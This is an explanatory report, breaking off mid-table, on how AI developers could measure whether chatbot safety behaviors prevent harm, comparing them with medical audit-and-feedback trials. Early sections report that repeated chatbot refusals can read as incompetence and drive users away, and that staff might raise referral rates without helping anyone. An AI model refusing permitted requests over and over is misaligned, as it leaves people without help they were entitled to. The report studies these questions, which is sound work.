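# How AI developers can learn whether their models' safety behaviors prevent harm

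## What it takes to know whether a safety behavior works

A safety behavior is something that a deployed AI system or its operator does to prevent harm. AI companies design chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to act in particular ways when a conversation suggests that someone could come to harm. A chatbot may refuse to plan a dangerous diet, or give the number of a crisis line to a user who mentions suicide. The company may also alert a relative or close an account. Companies can easily count these behaviors from their own records, but any record of what happens to people afterwards is in hospital or police files.

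### From response to outcome

When a safety behavior prevents harm, it usually does so through what someone does in reaction to it. The chain runs from the system's response, to the reaction of the user or another person, to the downstream outcome, meaning what happens to the user or others after the conversation. The table gives one example for each kind of safety behavior.

| Safety behavior | Possible reactions | Possible downstream outcomes |
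|---|---|---|
| Refusal: the chatbot declines to plan a crash diet | The user drops the idea, or asks another chatbot | The user stays well or becomes ill |
| Crisis referral: the chatbot gives a suicidal user a helpline number | The user calls, or ignores the number | The user gets through the crisis or attempts suicide |
| Alert: the company tells a parent that a teenager wrote about self-harm | The parent finds help, misses the message or reacts with anger | The teenager gets care, or hides the distress better |
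| Ban: the company closes the account of a user who describes an attack | The user gives up the plan, or opens a second account | The attack does or does not take place |

The middle column shows where a well-intended safety behavior can fail. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) points out that users respond differently to a refusal depending on its wording, and that people may read an occasional refusal as caution but repeated refusals as incompetence. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that repeating a refusal word for word does not remove the risk, because the user either escalates or stops interacting. The company cannot tell whether a user who stops interacting has reconsidered the request or taken it elsewhere.

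### Counting responses and counting effects

Medicine has standard terms for the two ends of this chain, "process" and "outcome". They come from Avedis Donabedian's 1966 model of care, which also includes structure, such as staff and equipment. A process measure counts what the provider did, and an outcome measure counts what happened to people afterwards. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives the share of people who receive a mammogram as an example of a process measure and the death rate after surgery as an example of an outcome measure. Most publicly reported quality measures in American health care are process measures.

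Proxies are outcomes that fall between a safety behavior and the harm it is meant to prevent. *A systematic review of electronic audit and feedback* counts deaths as true clinical endpoints and reaching a target blood pressure as a proxy endpoint. For a crisis referral, a call to the helpline is a similar proxy, because it is closer to the harm than the referral is but does not measure the harm itself.

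The chatbot equivalent of a process measure is the share of conversations in which the system responded as its developer intended. Chatbots appear to score very high on this measure for crisis referral. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). In each conversation, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts. The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of the conversations.

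The researchers then had the simulated user decline help, up to ten times, for as long as the chatbot kept recommending it. Claude Opus 5.5, the least persistent chatbot, kept recommending help through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most persistent, through 9.94. In all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer one persisted less. Real users also decline help. Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people who see crisis line information while searching online about suicide call the line.

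On another process measure from the same audit, the less persistent chatbot did better. After a refusal, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies, while Claude Opus 5.5 asked every time. These figures can't show which of the two would keep more people alive. The researchers call the right degree of persistence an open question that needs experimental evidence on whether people seek help. Their audit could not supply that evidence because it involved no human participants. It also tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, so the apps may behave differently.

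Outcome measures would come closer to an answer, but they are not sufficient either. AHRQ warns that an outcome has many causes, many of them beyond the provider's control. A chatbot popular with very distressed people could have more suicides among its users than a rival with worse safeguards. To know what difference a safety behavior made, developers need the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without it.

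These numbers can be far apart. Suppose that 1,000 people at risk of suicide talk to a chatbot in one month, and it gives all of them a crisis number. Of these people, 130 call, but 100 of them would have called anyway because they already knew the number or a friend had urged them to use it.

- The company's dashboard shows 1,000 referrals, a perfect score.
- A survey of the users would find 130 calls, or 13%.
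- The effect of the referral is 130 − 100 = 30 additional calls, or 3 for every 100 people who saw the number.

To learn whether those 30 calls prevent any harm, developers also need to estimate what would have happened without them. Some of the callers would have been safe anyway, and others may come to harm despite calling.

The figure of 100 is hard to establish because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the crisis number. The usual remedy is a randomized trial, which assigns people to different treatments by chance so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the treatment. If a second group of 1,000 similar people did not get the number and 100 of them called, the difference between the groups would be an estimate of the referral's effect. If 150 of them called instead, the referral as worded would be putting people off, even though the dashboard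 would still show 1,000 referrals. Withholding a crisis number from people in danger is hard to justify, so a real trial would more likely compare two ways of offering it.

### Why developers rarely learn the outcome

The simplest obstacle is that developers usually can't see what happens after a conversation ends. If a user receives a crisis number and closes the app, the company won't learn what happened unless the user comes back and mentions it. Some users never come back, and others switch to a different product. Surveys are of limited help. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. One workshop participant expected that most people would ignore automated pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users would answer them. The report also cites research finding that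 the correct answers needed to check a deployed system often arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist.

Severe harms are also rare relative to the number of conversations. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in 1,000 at-risk users suffers a serious injury in a given month, and that a new safeguard prevents a tenth of these injuries. In two groups of 100,000 such users, a developer would expect about 100 injuries that month without the safeguard and 90 with it. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size, so the developer might not be able to tell that the safeguard works.

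Privacy is another obstacle. Following a person from a conversation about suicide to a hospital record is intrusive, and companies have good reasons to build systems that make it difficult. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) illustrates the trade-off. It analyzed 131,484 conversations in which people sought things like advice, counseling or company, using a tool that anonymizes and aggregates the data. It found that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons. But it looked at single conversations rather than at users over time, did not study real-world outcomes directly, and stated that it could make no causal claims about people's emotional outcomes.

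Outside researchers, by contrast, may be able to recruit patients or obtain health records, but they usually cannot see the conversations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability that five leading AI companies and six universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic ones dealt with high-stakes deployment questions such as persuasion or use in medicine. The paper attributes this partly to companies keeping usage data to themselves. In principle, the two kinds of data can be combined through record linkage, which matches data on the same people from two sources, such as product use and health records. That requires cooperation between organizations that are not used to working together, as well as the users' consent or some other legal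 basis.

Developers have three sources of information. The first is telemetry, the data a company collects automatically as people use its product. It includes the results of classifiers, which are programs that sort conversations by topic or risk. Telemetry is plentiful and quick to collect, but it doesn't show what happens after a conversation ends.

Incident reports are accounts of a harmful event or near miss that someone sends to a company, an authority or a public database. They record outcomes, often terrible ones, but not the number of people or conversations in which the event could have occurred. Without that denominator, nobody can calculate a rate. The reports are also a skewed selection. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that databases built on voluntary reports may hold the events that drew the most public attention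 rather than the most probable or most severe ones.

The third source is outside outcome studies, in which researchers follow people who use chatbots and record what happens to them. These studies can come closest to showing what would have happened otherwise, but they are slow and may describe a model that its developer has already replaced. For now, the three sources together provide little evidence. Ziosi and colleagues call the evidence that safeguards for advanced AI work "severely limited", even though rules such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already require monitoring after release.

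### Why medicine is the comparison

Ambulance crews, like AI developers, make decisions that affect people's lives many times a day, often without learning the result. They hand a patient over at the hospital and drive to the next call. *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback* (Kästner, Lücker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 428 German ambulance staff, more than half of whom reported six or more calls in 24 hours. Among emergency physicians, 57.5% at least occasionally heard how a patient's treatment continued, compared with 14.3% to 29.2% of other staff, depending on their profession. Those who did hear mostly found out by asking hospital staff themselves. Most respondents worked in a single German state, so the percentages may not hold for the whole country, but *Exploring paramedic perceptions of feedback using a phenomenological approach* also finds that paramedics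 rarely learn the consequences of their decisions.

*Types and effects of feedback for emergency ambulance staff* links the lack of feedback to the "discrete episodes of care" that crews deliver, largely cut off from the rest of the health service. The *FPHC Wellbeing Charter*, a document for clinicians who work outside hospitals, lists scarce resources and perceived rules on handling patient information as the main barriers to feedback. Without it, mistakes go uncorrected. Kästner and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,000 patients in the state of Brandenburg, in which over 20% of emergency physicians' suspected diagnoses before arrival at the hospital differed from the final hospital diagnosis.

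Doctors have worried about this for more than a century. In the early 1900s the American surgeon Ernest Codman argued that every hospital should follow every patient long enough to learn how the treatment turned out. Codman called this the "end results idea". Ivers and Foy (2025), in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change*, count Codman among the forerunners of what is now called audit and feedback, which means measuring professionals' practice over a period and giving them the results so that they can improve. Outcome feedback is the narrower case in which practitioners learn what happened to the people they served.

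Researchers have tested audit and feedback far more thoroughly than anything comparable in AI. Cochrane's systematic review *Audit and feedback* covers 292 randomized trials. Physicians received the feedback in 81% of them, and the improvements were mostly small to moderate.

The comparison with clinical audit has limits. A doctor who receives a report can change what they do with the next patient, whereas a chatbot's behavior changes when a company retrains the model or rewrites its instructions, and then it changes for millions of people at once. More importantly, an audit needs a standard to measure against. Ivers and Foy quote a formula in which research discovers the right thing to do and audit makes sure that "the thing is done right". Clinical audits can usually take their standards from guidelines and the studies behind them, but for much of what chatbots do in a crisis, that research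 hasn't been done, as the uncertainty about persistence shows. A developer that audits its own referrals may therefore be making sure that its chatbots consistently do something that doesn't help.

### Two questions to ask of any evidence

According to Ivers and Foy, audit and feedback assumes that the relevant aspects of quality can be measured accurately and quickly, and that professionals who learn of a gap between what they do and what they should do will try to close it. These assumptions suggest two questions to ask about company data, incident reports and outcome studies. Does the evidence reflect a real effect on people, rather than just activity or events that would have happened anyway? And does it change what its recipients do?

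Good measurement and effective feedback don't always occur together. Established clinical audit programs invest heavily in accurate data, yet Ivers and Foy report that some of them neglect the feedback itself, which may reach the wrong people or come without a recommended action. Feedback can also be very effective at changing behavior while relying on a poor measure, and then people manipulate the figures or neglect whatever the audit leaves out. If staff at an AI company work toward a higher referral rate, they may well achieve it without any more people calling for help.

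For developers, the second question also involves motive, because they have a product to defend and a clinician who gets a disappointing report usually doesn't. Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies best placed to see the risks of deployed AI have economic and reputational reasons to play them down. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe complained of a lack of incentives to report incidents. A company may therefore receive good evidence about outcomes and change nothing, however well the evidence is presented.

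## The review of 292 feedback trials in health care

Health researchers have tested hundreds of times whether giving professionals information about their own performance changes what they do. The fullest account of the results is a review of audit and feedback by Cochrane, an international network that summarizes medical research. Noah Ivers, who led the review, also co-wrote *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change*, so the two are not independent sources. The review appeared in March 2025, and a 2026 version repeats its main figures. Both use searches up to June 2020, so some of the large trials described below are too recent to be among the 292 trials reviewed.

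The review included trials that randomly assigned health professionals, gave at least one group feedback, and objectively measured what the professionals did afterwards. The most common targets were prescribing (47% of the trials) and test ordering (35%). These are process measures, so they don't show how patients fared. Feedback was rarely the only intervention. Of the study groups, 56% also received some education and 15% received reminders, so the education may explain part of the improvement in some trials. Cochrane rated the certainty of the main result as moderate and judged 39% of the trials to be at high risk of bias.

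### How much feedback changes

In 177 of the trials, researchers compared how often professionals did something, such as prescribing a recommended drug, with and without feedback. These trials produced 558 results. The median gain in desired practice was 2.7 percentage points. At least a quarter of the results showed no gain or a loss, and a quarter showed a gain of 8.6 points or more. The weighted mean gain was 6.2 points, more than twice the median.

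Both figures are correct, but one is a median and the other is a mean. The median is the middle result when all the results are put in order of size, so a few very successful trials can raise the mean much more than the median. If five trials found gains of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 20 points, the median would be 3 and the mean 6. Cochrane's mean also gives more weight to larger trials, after adjusting for the tendency of patients at the same clinic to receive similar care.

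The table applies the review's figures to a practice that doctors follow 60% of the time.

| Figure from the review | Gain in percentage points | New rate, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.0 | 60.0% |
| Median | 2.7 | 62.7% |
| Weighted mean | 6.2 | 66.2% |
| Upper quartile | 8.6 | 68.6% |

If doctors give a recommended drug to 600 of every 1,000 eligible patients, the median gain would raise that number to 627 and the mean gain would raise it to 662. A clinic that plans a single feedback report on a single practice should probably expect a gain closer to the median, with a real chance of no improvement. The mean is the better guide for a health service that runs many such programs and cares about the total. The mean's 95% confidence interval, 4.1 to 8.2 points, does not include the median, because it describes the uncertainty about the average and not the range of results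 that a new program might see.

The gain from feedback also depends on how often doctors already follow the desired practice. The Cochrane review also reports the effect as an odds ratio of 1.47, which means that feedback multiplies the odds of the desired practice by 1.47. If doctors follow a practice 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 1.47 gives odds of about 2.2, which corresponds to a rate of 68.8%, a gain of nearly nine points. If doctors already follow the practice 90% of the time, the same odds ratio raises the rate to 93%, a gain of only three points. The mean gain of 6.2 points is an average over practices with very different starting rates. The review also found larger effects where performance was initially poor.

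The 2012 edition of the review, which covered 140 trials, reported a median gain of 4.3 points. The drop to 2.7 need not mean that feedback has become less effective. According to *A systematic review of electronic audit and feedback*, the earlier figure was a weighted median and left out trials with a high risk of bias. Ivers and Foy report that effects have grown slightly over the past decade.

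A narrower review, *Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2025), combined 56 randomized trials and found a similar mix of benefit and inconsistency. Feedback reduced total antibiotic prescribing by 11% in the 21 trials that measured it. Doctors who received feedback also started 23% fewer unnecessary courses (16 trials) and chose broad-spectrum antibiotics, which act against many kinds of bacteria, 17% less often (17 trials). These are relative reductions, so they can't be compared directly with Cochrane's percentage points. A doctor who goes from 100 prescriptions to 89 has made an 11% relative reduction, whatever share of patients that represents.

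For total volume, Xu and colleagues report a heterogeneity statistic (I²) of 97%, which means that an estimated 97% of the variation between trial results reflects real differences between the trials rather than chance. With so much real variation, the average result does not reliably predict what the next program will achieve, and it is more useful to know why some programs did much better than others.

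### Searching for the features that matter

Cochrane looked for reasons with meta-regression, a statistical method that treats each trial as one data point and asks whether trials with a certain feature tended to have larger effects. For a local champion, a respected colleague who presents the feedback and encourages people to act on it, the calculation looks like this in simplified form:

gain = a + b × champion + c × starting performance + d × number of additional measures

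"Champion" is 1 for trials that used a champion and 0 for the others, so b is the estimated difference in gain between trials with and without a champion that had the same starting performance and number of additional measures, such as training.

In this analysis, gains were larger when recipients saw their own data rather than their team's, when the feedback compared them with top performers or a benchmark, and when the champion was someone they already had a relationship with. Interactive delivery, help with using the feedback, and action plans were also associated with larger gains. Comparing recipients with the average of all peers made no significant difference, and neither did the number of indicators or recipients' involvement in writing the action plan. Trials that delivered feedback repeatedly had smaller effects, which the reviewers had not expected.

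These findings are associations between trials. Doctors within a trial were randomly assigned to receive feedback, but trials were not randomly assigned to have a champion. A hospital with a respected senior doctor willing to spend time on the project may also have staff who would have responded well to a plain letter. The regression can adjust for starting performance but not for unmeasured enthusiasm. Cochrane calls the analyses exploratory and says that the conclusions need confirmation. *A systematic review of electronic audit and feedback* similarly says that comparisons between trials, including its own and those in Cochrane's 2012 edition, are too indirect for firm conclusions.

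The finding about repetition calls for caution because it reversed between 2012 and 2025. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* summarizes the 2012 results, in which feedback had larger effects when recipients got it more than once. In the 2025 results, repeated feedback had smaller effects. Researchers may now repeat feedback mainly when they expect a habit to be hard to change, or one-off trials may measure the effect before it fades. It is also possible that neither association is causal.

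Some of the earlier associations rested on very few trials. The 2012 edition found larger effects when a supervisor or colleague delivered the feedback, but *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?*, an analysis of 62 trials from that edition, counted only six such trials. In 85% of the trials the source was the investigators or unclear, and 61% included neither an explicit goal nor an action plan. Ivers and Foy note that the estimate of feedback's overall effect had already stabilized by 2003, after 30 trials. Researchers kept testing whether feedback works, which did little to show how to make it work better.

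A stronger test gives everyone feedback and randomly varies one feature of it. The Cochrane review found some trials of this kind. They support including a comparison with peers and designing feedback to help recipients identify the most important problems and act on them. For most other features, the evidence comes from associations, studies of several measures used together, and a few individual trials.

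### Who sends the feedback

Ivers and Foy write that clinicians who receive disappointing figures commonly respond that their patients are different, that the data are inadequate, or that they don't know how to do better. Unlike a printed report, a colleague who knows the clinic can address all three responses, which makes the association with local champions plausible. But champions require time and money, and Ivers and Foy are uncertain whether the benefits justify the investment.

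One trial they describe assigned eight rural hospitals in Kenya to two ways of improving the care of children. The more intensive program combined face-to-face feedback with local facilitation, supervision and more support for training, while the other hospitals received written feedback, guidelines and lectures. After 18 months, 91.9% of children in the intensive group who needed a loading dose of quinine, a malaria drug, received it, against 66.7% in the other group. All four parts of the intensive program may have contributed to its success. In a trial at 25 Chinese hospitals, a program cut antibiotic use for children's colds and similar infections by an estimated 29 percentage points. It combined guidelines, training, education for parents and monthly peer review of doctors' prescribing. Both effects are many times Cochrane's median, but neither trial can show how much the person delivering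 the feedback contributed.

*Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics* (Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues, 2016) tested the other extreme, a letter from a distant authority. The trial included 1,581 general practices across England, the clinics where family doctors (GPs) work, whose antibiotic prescribing was in the top 20% for their area. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to receive the letter. In September 2014 England's chief medical officer wrote to all 3,227 GPs in that half, telling them that their practice prescribed more antibiotics than 80% of practices in the area. The letter suggested that they advise patients on self-care, write prescriptions for patients to use only if they don't get better, and discuss the issue with colleagues.

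Over the next six months, the practices that received letters dispensed 127.0 antibiotic items per 1,000 patients, after adjustment for age and sex, against 131.3 in the others. This 3.3% reduction meant an estimated 73,406 fewer items, and printing and postage cost about six pence per item avoided. When the other practices also received the letter, at the end of March 2015, the difference almost disappeared. The researchers also randomly assigned the practices to receive either posters and leaflets for patients or nothing. The posters and leaflets did not reduce prescribing.

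The control practices received no letter, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chief medical officer's name from the effects of the advice or the comparison with other practices. Hallsworth and colleagues acknowledge this and call for research that varies the messenger, the timing and the content. Later letters in England suggest that an eminent sender is not enough to change prescribing. *Using text and charts to provide social norm feedback to general practices* (Gold, Sallis and colleagues, 2022) reports three trials with 1,909 practices in the winter of 2018–19. In one, 344 practices received a letter from the chief medical officer about their high share of broad-spectrum antibiotics, and 344 similar practices received nothing. The letter did not change that share.

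*Provision of social norms feedback to general practices* reports a trial of another letter, sent to practices whose prescribing had risen. The letter told them they were in the minority of practices with an increase of more than 4%. Researchers randomized 930 practices and found that the letter had no effect compared with no letter. Prescribing fell in both groups, so without the control group the health service could easily have credited the letter with the fall.

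Gold and colleagues suggest several reasons why their letters may have failed. In two of the three trials, the comparison group also received a letter of a kind that had worked before, which left less room for a difference. Antibiotic prescribing was already falling nationally, and 2018 was at least the fourth year of such letters. The sender may still matter, but the success of the 2014 letter can't be attributed to its signature alone.

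### What recipients compare themselves with

The evidence for a demanding comparator is more direct. It includes a 2001 trial by Kiefe, Allison and colleagues, which used what they called achievable benchmarks. *Improving stroke prevention therapy for patients with atrial fibrillation in primary care* describes such a benchmark as the median score of the top 10% of peers. Suppose 100 doctors vaccinate 55% of their eligible patients on average, and the median among the best ten is 80%. A doctor who vaccinates 57% is above average and may see nothing to fix. But that doctor is 23 points below the benchmark, and can't easily call it unrealistic because colleagues have already reached it.

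Both groups in the 2001 trial received the same improvement program and feedback, but only one also saw the achievable benchmark. According to *Effectiveness of educational interventions for healthcare workers on vaccination dialogue*, vaccination rose by 18 percentage points with the benchmark and by 6 points without it. Because the groups differed only in this respect, researchers can be much more confident that the benchmark caused the 12-point difference than they can be about any effect estimated by a meta-regression. However, this was a single trial of a simple task. A doctor can offer a vaccine in a few minutes, and a benchmark might have less effect on practices that take more effort to change.

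Comparison with ordinary peers can also work, as it did in the 2014 letter. The letter's recipients were all among the heaviest prescribers in their area, so even the average was far below their own rate. This may explain why the letter worked even though Cochrane found that comparison with the average was not associated with a significant gain. Such a comparison gives a doctor near the middle little reason to change, and might reassure one who is slightly better than average. So the best comparator probably depends on how much room the recipient has to improve.

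### Whose data, and what to do about them

Prescribing data in England identify the practice, not the individual GP. Gold and colleagues point out that GPs who learn their practice has a high rate often attribute it to their colleagues. Australia has data on individual doctors, and a letter there that used a bar chart to compare GPs' own antibiotic prescribing with that of their peers reduced prescribing by 12.3% relative to no letter. To test whether the chart could explain the larger effect in Australia, Gold and colleagues sent the usual English letter to 409 practices and the same letter with a chart based on the Australian design to another 409. They found no difference in overall prescribing, but the trial was too small to exclude a modest benefit.

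Individual data therefore probably explain some of the gap between the two countries, though Australian doctors were also receiving such a letter for the first time. A finding from the English trial of 2014 fits this explanation. Hallsworth and colleagues found that the letter had less effect in larger practices. For every 1,000 additional patients, the reduction shrank by 0.47 items per 1,000 patients, from an overall average of 4.27. On that estimate, a practice with 4,000 more patients than the average would have seen a reduction of about 2.4. Larger practices usually have more doctors, so each can more easily assume that someone else is responsible. But practice size was not randomized, so other differences between large and small practices could explain the weaker effect.

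Feedback based on individual data can also identify particular decisions. O'Connor, Glasziou and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of an Individualized Audit and Feedback Intervention*, tested this with 3,819 Australian GPs who ordered unusually many scans and X-rays for back, neck and joint pain. For most such patients, guidelines advise against imaging as a first step. The researchers assigned 764 GPs to receive no letter and the rest to four groups, which differed in whether the GPs got one letter or two and in how the letter displayed the data. The standard version had a graph comparing the doctor's overall rate with that of peers and a table of 11 types of imaging. The enhanced version highlighted in yellow each type for which the doctor was in the top 20%.

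Over 12 months, GPs who received any letter made 27.7 imaging requests per 1,000 consultations, against 30.4 in the control group, a reduction of about 9%. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Reducing Overuse of Diagnostic Imaging* (2022), which gives results for all four versions of the letter, reports that the standard letter lowered the rate by about 2.4 requests after six months and 2.3 after twelve. Yellow shading lowered it by another 0.79 and 0.70, so it seems to have added almost a third to the letter's effect in the first year. By 18 months the difference had shrunk to 0.36, which could have been due to chance. The first-year benefit agrees with Cochrane's conclusion from head-to-head trials that feedback works better when recipients can see what deserves their attention first.

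Feedback also helps more when its recipients can act on it. In a trial described by Ivers and Foy, 144 general practices in West Yorkshire, England, received quarterly reports, comparisons with the top quarter of performers, templates for action plans and computer searches that identified patients for review. High-risk prescribing fell from 7.2% to 5.2%. The same package had no effect on targets such as diabetes control, which depend on what patients do as well as what doctors decide. An action plan presumably helps most when the action is within the recipient's power. The Cochrane review's finding that action plans were associated with larger gains is consistent with this, but the West Yorkshire trial can't show what the templates added because it tested the whole package.

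### Repetition and delay

Cochrane's meta-regression associated repeated feedback with smaller improvements than a single report, although theory predicts the opposite. Ivers and Foy explain that busy clinicians can easily put aside one set of disappointing figures but find it harder to ignore a persistent gap, especially if their peers are improving. Given this conflict, the trial by O'Connor and colleagues is especially useful because it varied repetition at random.

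GPs in the two-letter groups learned from their first letter, in November 2019, that another would follow in nine to twelve months. The announcement alone seems to have made no difference. After 12 months, just before the second letter could take effect, the one-letter and two-letter GPs had both made an average of 27.7 requests per 1,000 consultations. After 18 months, GPs who had received two letters averaged 25.8 and those who had received one averaged 26.6. The difference of 0.79 (interval 0.26 to 1.30) is unlikely to be due to chance.

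That difference looks small partly because the researchers calculated cumulative rates over 18 months, and the second letter could affect only the last six. If the doctors saw about as many patients throughout, the difference within those six months was roughly 2.4 requests per 1,000 consultations, close to the reduction of 2.8 that the first letters produced in their first six months. The second letter therefore helped this group of doctors. The trial doesn't show that a third or tenth letter would do the same, and the English experience suggests that it might not, although an evaluation of the letter for the winter of 2016–17 still found a 3.7% reduction in antibiotic prescribing.

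There is little direct evidence on the effect of delay between a professional's action and the feedback about it. Cochrane did not test delay in its meta-regressions, and none of the trials described here compared recent data with older data. Ivers and Foy recommend avoiding long delays because recipients are thought more likely to accept recent data as a fair picture of their work. This is a reasonable expectation, but they do not cite a trial of delay to support it.

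*Ethical issues in implementation research* reports on a British trial of X-ray requests from 247 general practices. Educational reminder messages reduced requests for X-rays of the lower back and knee by about 20%, while audit and feedback reduced them by about 1%, which was indistinguishable from no effect. The trial can't isolate the value of a prompt response because the two methods differed in content as well as timing. Doctors received instructions in the reminders and a record of their own past practice in the audit reports.

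The Australian imaging trial suggests that feedback can work even when the data are old. Its first letters went out on November 8, 2019, and described requests from the calendar year 2018, so the data were about ten to 22 months old. Requests still fell by 10.6% over the following six months, though fresher data might have produced a larger drop. The GPs' habits had probably changed little since 2018, so the figures still described them. A company that has replaced its chatbot since the data were collected would have more reason to disregard the data.

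## Trials that told clinicians what became of their patients

The antibiotic and imaging letters showed doctors how often they prescribed a drug or ordered a scan, but not how their patients fared. Fewer researchers have tested feedback on patients' outcomes. They have sent clinicians letters about patients who died of an overdose, given surgical teams charts of their complications, and shown psychotherapists regular scores of their clients' symptoms. The overdose letter trials measured only what the clinicians did next, while the surgical and psychotherapy trials also measured what happened to patients.

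### Letters about fatal overdoses

Doctors who prescribe opioid painkillers can easily get a misleading picture of the results, because they see the patients who return for another prescription but not those who die of an overdose. Roneet Lev, an emergency physician in San Diego, once prescribed 15 opioid pills to a patient with a broken eye socket. According to the Associated Press' *Doctors nudged by overdose letter prescribe fewer* (2018), Lev did not know that another doctor had given the patient 300 painkillers the day before. She later found her name in research data on fatal overdoses.

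The data came from a trial, published in *Science* in 2018, that Lev ran with Jason Doctor of the University of Southern California and others. The team identified 170 people in one county who had died of a prescription overdose within a year, and 861 clinicians who had prescribed to them, according to NIH's *Learning about fatal opioid overdoses changes prescribing behavior* (2018). The researchers randomly divided the deaths into two groups, so clinicians who had treated the same person went into the same group. The county medical examiner's office, which investigates such deaths, sent a letter to each of the 404 clinicians in one group and none to the other 457.

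The letter named the patient and gave the date of death. Scientific American's *Doctors Prescribe Fewer Opioids after Learning of Patient Deaths* reports that the letter also recommended checking the state's prescription database, keeping prescriptions short and weak, and not combining opioids with benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives.

Psychiatric News' *Opioid Prescribing Found to Drop After Physicians Notified of Patient Death* (2018) gives the results in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), a unit that puts opioids of different strengths on one scale. Daily prescribing per clinician fell from 72.5 to 65.7 MME in the letter group and went from 71.6 to 71.7 in the control group. The effect is the difference between these two changes:

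(65.7 − 72.5) − (71.7 − 71.6) = −6.9 MME

The reduction was about 9.5% of the letter group's starting level, or 9.7% in the researchers' statistical model. A standard Vicodin pill contains 5 MME, so the average clinician prescribed the equivalent of one or two fewer pills a day. Clinicians who received the letter were also about 7% less likely to start new patients on opioids.

The trial can't show how much of the effect came from the news of the death and how much from the rest of the letter, because the control group received neither the advice nor any other message from an official. The researchers suggested that clinicians may prescribe more carefully when they feel watched. To isolate the effect of the news, they would have needed a third group that received the same letter without it. NIH notes that earlier letters about heavy opioid prescribing had not changed behavior, which suggests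 that news of the death mattered. But the English antibiotic letter of 2014 and the Australian imaging letters worked without mentioning any harm to a patient.

*Effect of Prescriber Notifications of Patient's Fatal Overdose on Opioid Prescribing* (Doctor, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) followed 809 of the clinicians for a year. The table shows their weekly prescribing in MME. These are adjusted averages that leave out extreme values, so they don't match the daily figures above.

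| Period | Letter group | Control group | Extra reduction with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the letter | 328 | 329 | |
| Months 1 to 3 | 264 | 289 | 25 |
| Months 4 to 12 | 132 | 142 | 9 |

By the last period, prescribing had fallen by 60% in the letter group and 57% in the control group, so the letter did not cause most of the fall.

The extra reduction shrank from 25 MME to 9, as Michael Barnett, a health policy researcher at Harvard, pointed out in Medical News Today's *Why researchers say doctors should be told when a patient overdoses*. The effect lasted better in relative terms because both groups were prescribing much less by then. Doctor and his co-authors estimate that prescribing fell 7.1% more in the letter group during months 4 to 12, with an interval from 0.4% to 13.8%. They found no significant weakening over time, but also no reduction in high-dose prescriptions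 in those months.

Los Angeles County later required its medical examiner to send the standard letter, which allowed researchers to test an addition to it. *A randomized trial looking at planning prompts to reduce opioid prescribing* (Doctor, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) assigned 541 clinicians to receive either the standard letter or a version with a planning prompt, an instruction that ties an action to a situation. The prompt advised clinicians to keep the letter's recommendations at hand when their next patient came in with pain.

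Over the following year, opioid prescribing fell 12.9% more with the prompt than without it (interval 6.8% to 18.5%). Every clinician in the trial learned of a death, so the difference reflects the effect of the prompt. This is stronger evidence for telling recipients what to do than the West Yorkshire package could provide. The prompt appeared to help most among the 41 clinicians who had lost more than one patient and received several letters, but this comes from an unplanned analysis of a very small group.

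None of these trials shows that the letters saved lives. KFF Health News' *Clinicians Who Learn Of A Patient’s Opioid Death Modestly Cut Back* points out that the 2018 study did not measure any effect on patient deaths, and the Los Angeles researchers list the same gap among their limitations. Deaths were probably too rare for a trial of this size to show whether the letters prevented any. If 85 patients in each half of the San Diego trial would otherwise have died in the following year, as in the original data, and the letter had prevented a tenth of the deaths in one half, the researchers would have been comparing about 77 deaths with 85.

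Less prescribing is also not always better for patients. According to Scientific American, some advocates worry that rapid cuts can hurt people who need painkillers and drive some of them to illicit drugs. For that reason, both Doctor and Andrew Kolodny, an opioid policy researcher who was not involved in the trial, thought a small reduction might be the responsible choice.

### Control charts for surgical teams

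If a surgical department's repeat operations rise from 10 to 13 per 100 patients in a quarter, the team needs to know whether something has gone wrong or the rise is just chance. A control chart, which the American physicist Walter Shewhart devised for factories about a century ago, helps to tell the two apart.

The chart plots the share of patients with a particular complication in each quarter. A center line marks the hospital's own average, and limits on either side show how far the share would normally stray by chance. Their distance from the center depends on the standard deviation:

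standard deviation = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the average share and n is the number of patients in the quarter. If a department treats 100 patients a quarter and an average of 10% need another operation, the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The warning limits are two standard deviations from the average, at 4% and 16%, and the control limits are three away, at 1% and 19%. By chance alone, about 1 in 22 quarters would fall outside the warning limits and 3 in 1,000 outside the control limits.

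Duclos, Chollet and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts*, counted a result as a signal if one quarter fell outside the control limits, or if two out of three successive quarters fell outside the warning limits. For the department in the example, a bad year might look like this:

| Quarter | Repeat operations per 100 patients | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
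| 1 | 9 | Ordinary variation |
| 2 | 13 | Ordinary variation |
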